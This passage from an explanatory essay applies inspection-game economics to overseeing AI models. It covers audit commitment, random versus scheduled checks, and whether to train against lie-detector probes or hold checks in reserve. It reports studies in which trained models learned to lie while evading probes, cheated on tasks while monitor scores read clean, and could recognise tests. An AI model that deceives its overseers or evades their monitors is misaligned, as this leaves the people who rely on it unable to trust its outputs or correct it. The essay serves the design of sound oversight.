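The firm does much better if it can commit to an inspection probability in advance. The provider is indifferent at 12.5%, so the firm should promise slightly more, such as 13%. The provider then always screens, and the firm's expected cost falls to $65,000, about a tenth of what it was. The penalty now matters too, because doubling it would let the firm inspect half as often and still get full compliance.

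*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this result to an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over many periods. An inspector that commits can keep the same random schedule as before, but the inspected party now obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. In the paper, a roulette wheel or similar device decides each period whether to inspect, so that the inspected party can verify the probability. Violations begin once the inspections run out, so a firm that buys two inspections a year and uses both by June has no deterrent until January if the provider knows that both have been used.

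None of the committed inspections finds a violation, so by the earlier rule each one has no value of information. Their value comes from changing the provider's decision, not the firm's. The commitment is hard to keep because before every inspection the firm can expect a clean result and save $0.5m by cancelling. But if the provider comes to expect cancellations, it will start skipping the screening.

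False alarms weaken the deterrent because a provider that follows the rules may have to pay the penalty anyway. The required probability of inspection rises to *g* / ((*s* − *f*)*D*), or 13.3% here. With *f* at 40%, it would be 25%.

### Asking first and verifying some of the answers

The firm can also ask the provider whether the update has any known faults and pay to check only some of the answers. Economists call this costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party knows the outcome and others must pay to verify it, as when an entrepreneur reports a project's earnings to an investor. The best contract in Townsend's analysis resembles a loan, and the investor checks only when the entrepreneur reports too little income to repay it.

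The contract verifies low reports because those are the ones an entrepreneur would want to make falsely. An AI provider would instead be tempted to submit a false clean report. The firm can usually act on an admission of a serious fault without verifying it. Most reports will be clean, so the firm can't afford to verify them all, but it can verify a random share. If hiding a known fault saves the provider $1m, committing to audit 13% of clean reports is enough to make disclosure the provider's better choice, at an average cost of about $65,000 per update.

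This works only for faults the provider knows about. In Townsend's analysis the entrepreneur knows the project's income, but a provider can pass on a poisoned model unknowingly. Suppose *p* is 1% and the provider knows of half the faults. Once it discloses those, *p* for the remaining updates is about 0.5%. An audit of every update would then be worth $0.30m, less than its price, but the firm would still face an expected loss of about $0.5m from faults nobody knows about.

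### Random or scheduled inspections

Townsend considered only contracts that either always or never verify a given report. Mookherjee and Png later showed that random verification is better when the borrower is risk-averse, as Ahmadzadeh (2024) recounts in *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*. The choice between random and predictable inspection depends largely on what the inspector can credibly promise.

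Ahmadzadeh analyses a regulator that wants strict standards and a company that privately knows its cost of meeting them. The regulator can pay to learn the cost, but it can't use fines or subsidies, and the company can leave if the standard is too strict. If the regulator can't commit to its inspections or its standards, inspecting at random is no better for it than inspecting predictably. The same is true if it can commit to its inspections and to the standards it sets without inspecting, provided it is more reluctant than the company to risk losing everything for a small gain. Under the best predictable policy, the regulator sets a common standard for low-cost companies without inspecting them, inspects companies with mid-range costs, and sets a standard so strict that the highest-cost companies leave. The AI equivalent is checking a developer's claim that a safeguard would be too expensive,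 rather than catching a developer that broke a rule.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) is closer to the advice firm's problem. A company's effort affects whether it complies, but only after a delay, and compliance then lasts for some time. The company can see whether it complies, while the inspector has to pay to find out and can't commit to future inspections. The inspector does best with a predictable cycle of inspections. If the company reports that it has stopped complying, it pays a continuing fine, smaller than the penalty for concealment, and inspections pause until it reports that it complies again.

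When the inspector can't commit to a plan in advance, a predictable schedule helps because the company can see when the inspector misses a date. The company then stops expecting inspections and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a reason to keep to the schedule. With random inspections, the company can't tell a skipped inspection from an ordinary gap. If the inspector can commit, however, random inspections cost less. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that an inspector could become able to commit by having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, and by keeping public records of them.

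The advice firm can use a fixed inspection date to check things the provider can't fix quickly, such as how it has collected training data over the past year. A fixed date works poorly for checking whether the provider keeps its logs switched on, since the provider could switch them on the day before. The firm needs to check the logs on random dates, which an outside auditor could draw.

### Monitoring when the risk changes

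*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a risk that rises and falls over time. Opportunities to break the rules arise only when the risk is high, for instance while a new hacking technique is circulating. The inspector learns about the risk only by monitoring. Each opportunity goes to a different member of a large population, who considers only the current chance of detection.

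An inspector that monitors only when the immediate benefit exceeds the cost does no better in the long run than one that ignores its data. It stops monitoring once the risk looks low enough, so it can't notice when the risk rises again. A firm that compares each inspection's immediate value with *K* has the same problem. The best policy in this analysis continues some monitoring even when the immediate benefit is less than the cost, because the results will improve later decisions. OpenAI sends its reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, which serves this purpose.

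The inspector's need for data also makes its monitoring more credible, which lowers the violation rate. But this benefit disappears if potential violators can see the data, because they can work out when the inspector thinks the risk is low. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest making inspection records public, which may seem to conflict with this. A firm could probably get most of both benefits by publishing the dates of its inspections and keeping the findings private.

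More monitoring doesn't always reduce harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes a company that, after paying a penalty, can redesign its conduct into a new violation, which the regulator then has to detect again. Because the penalty is capped, the company may keep doing this. Extra spending on AI monitoring deters the company only above a certain level, and below that level it may give the regulator more cases without reducing harm. If people have to review every flag, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

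### Training against a check

A developer with a probe for lying can keep it to check the finished model, or use it in training to discourage the answers it flags. This training may remove the lying, but it may also lower the probe's detection rate for any that remains.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested both possibilities with about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In their simulation, a careful reviewer judged the answers that a probe flagged, and a cheap reviewer judged the rest and tended to prefer undetected lies. They then trained models on these judgements with reinforcement learning. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. With a probe that caught 57%, the model lied in 93%, and almost all its answers scored below the probe's alarm threshold.

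Models changed from mostly honest to mostly deceptive at a detection rate of about 70–75%. In the inspection game, the change would come at a much lower rate. The reviewers' preferences corresponded to a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If every lie had the same chance *s* of detection, lying would earn 2 − 3*s* on average, so the truth would earn more once *s* exceeded one-third. The comparison is rough, because the models learned from a reward model that only approximated these values. But it suggests that *s* fell during training, as it does when a supplier can choose its violation.

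The training method also mattered. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour made models honest even with a probe that caught about 70% of lies. Training on a fixed set of answers, rather than on the model's own attempts, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on models with up to 405 billion weights. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot, and the team ran few experiments at the largest size. Probes built from a different kind of data raised many more false alarms, flagging more than 30% of truthful answers in one family of models.

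A clean result from a check used in training can't show whether the fault has gone. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports experiments in which a probe's score fell to its minimum while every trained model still cheated on its task, and recommends a separate check on behaviour. Suppose a developer starts at *p* = 4%, where it should withdraw the model unless a check clears it. If the developer believes that *s* is still 80%, a pass lowers its estimate of *p* to 0.87% and it runs the model. But if training has removed no faults and has lowered *s* to 20%, *p* after the pass is actually 3.4%, and running the model has an expected loss of $3.4m, compared with $1.9m for withdrawing it.

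The loss of detection may be reversible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a probe built from scratch on the trained model separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as one built on the original model. However, building it required labelled examples, which a developer worried about an unknown flaw does not have. Training can even help a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training intended to make a model's written reasoning more informative to a text monitor. Some versions raised the detection rate further, but with substantially more false alarms.

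Published detection rates usually come from checks that nobody has trained against. *Did you lie?* (2026), for example, reports lie-detector results obtained without such training and suggests that stronger claims may require tests on models trained against the detectors.

### Which checks to hold back

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses a search for a French speaker to illustrate the case for holding a check back. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase, the first person to succeed probably speaks French. If a poster offers £1m to anyone who can say a particular sentence in French, people who don't speak French will look it up, and success is no longer good evidence that someone speaks the language.

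A developer can therefore reject a model that fails a reserved check, train another without using the result, and still rely on the check's original detection rate. If the developer keeps adjusting training until a model passes, the check effectively becomes part of training. MacDermott also considers the objection that reserved checks may be too weak to matter. If only 1% of candidate models are sound, and sound ones are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is sound to only about 2%.

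*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes the opposing argument that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that ordinary training objectives already include many such measures, and that some are more useful in training while others are better held in reserve. The table compares the options for a developer that starts at *p* = 1%, with the standing values of *L*, *H* and *f*. It assumes that training against a check lowers its detection rate from 80% to 20%, and leaves out the price of the checks.

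| Use of the checks | *p* after training | *s* of the final check | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the check for the end | 1% | 80% | $0.30m |
| Train against it, removing 90% of faults | 0.1% | 20% | $0.10m |
| Train against it, removing half | 0.5% | 20% | $0.50m |
| Train against it, removing none | 1% | 20% | $0.90m |
| Train against it, removing half, and keep a different check for the end | 0.5% | 80% | $0.20m |

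A developer with one check should train against it only if this would remove more than about 70% of faults. With two checks, it can train against one and hold back the other, as long as training against the first doesn't also weaken the second. Developers could test this by planting a fault in a model, training against one check and measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the fault. The developer should hold back the check that would be hardest to replace.

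### Where the economic theory stops applying

A penalty in training changes an AI model's weights directly instead of imposing a fine, whether or not the model anticipates it. After training, an announced inspection schedule can affect a model's behaviour only if the model has information about the schedule and uses it in its reasoning. So a developer can't use *g* / (*sD*) to decide how often to inspect a model, and there is no reason to expect the model's fault rate to settle at *K* / (*sL*).

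A provider takes more care when it doesn't know which update the firm will inspect. Unpredictable checks can also be useful with a model that can recognise tests, even if they don't deter it, because a check that looks like ordinary use keeps *s* from falling.

One detection can also prevent far more harm in AI oversight than in the inspection game, where a regulator that catches one dishonest company has dealt with only that company. All copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a flaw that an auditor finds in one copy is present in every other copy, and the developer can withdraw or repair them all.

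The theory does apply to the company that trains the model. A provider that knows which probe its customers use could train the model against that probe and then show them all clean results, perhaps sincerely believing that it had fixed the fault. The advice firm's contract should therefore reserve at least one check for an outside auditor, who keeps the details of that check from the provider until training is finished.
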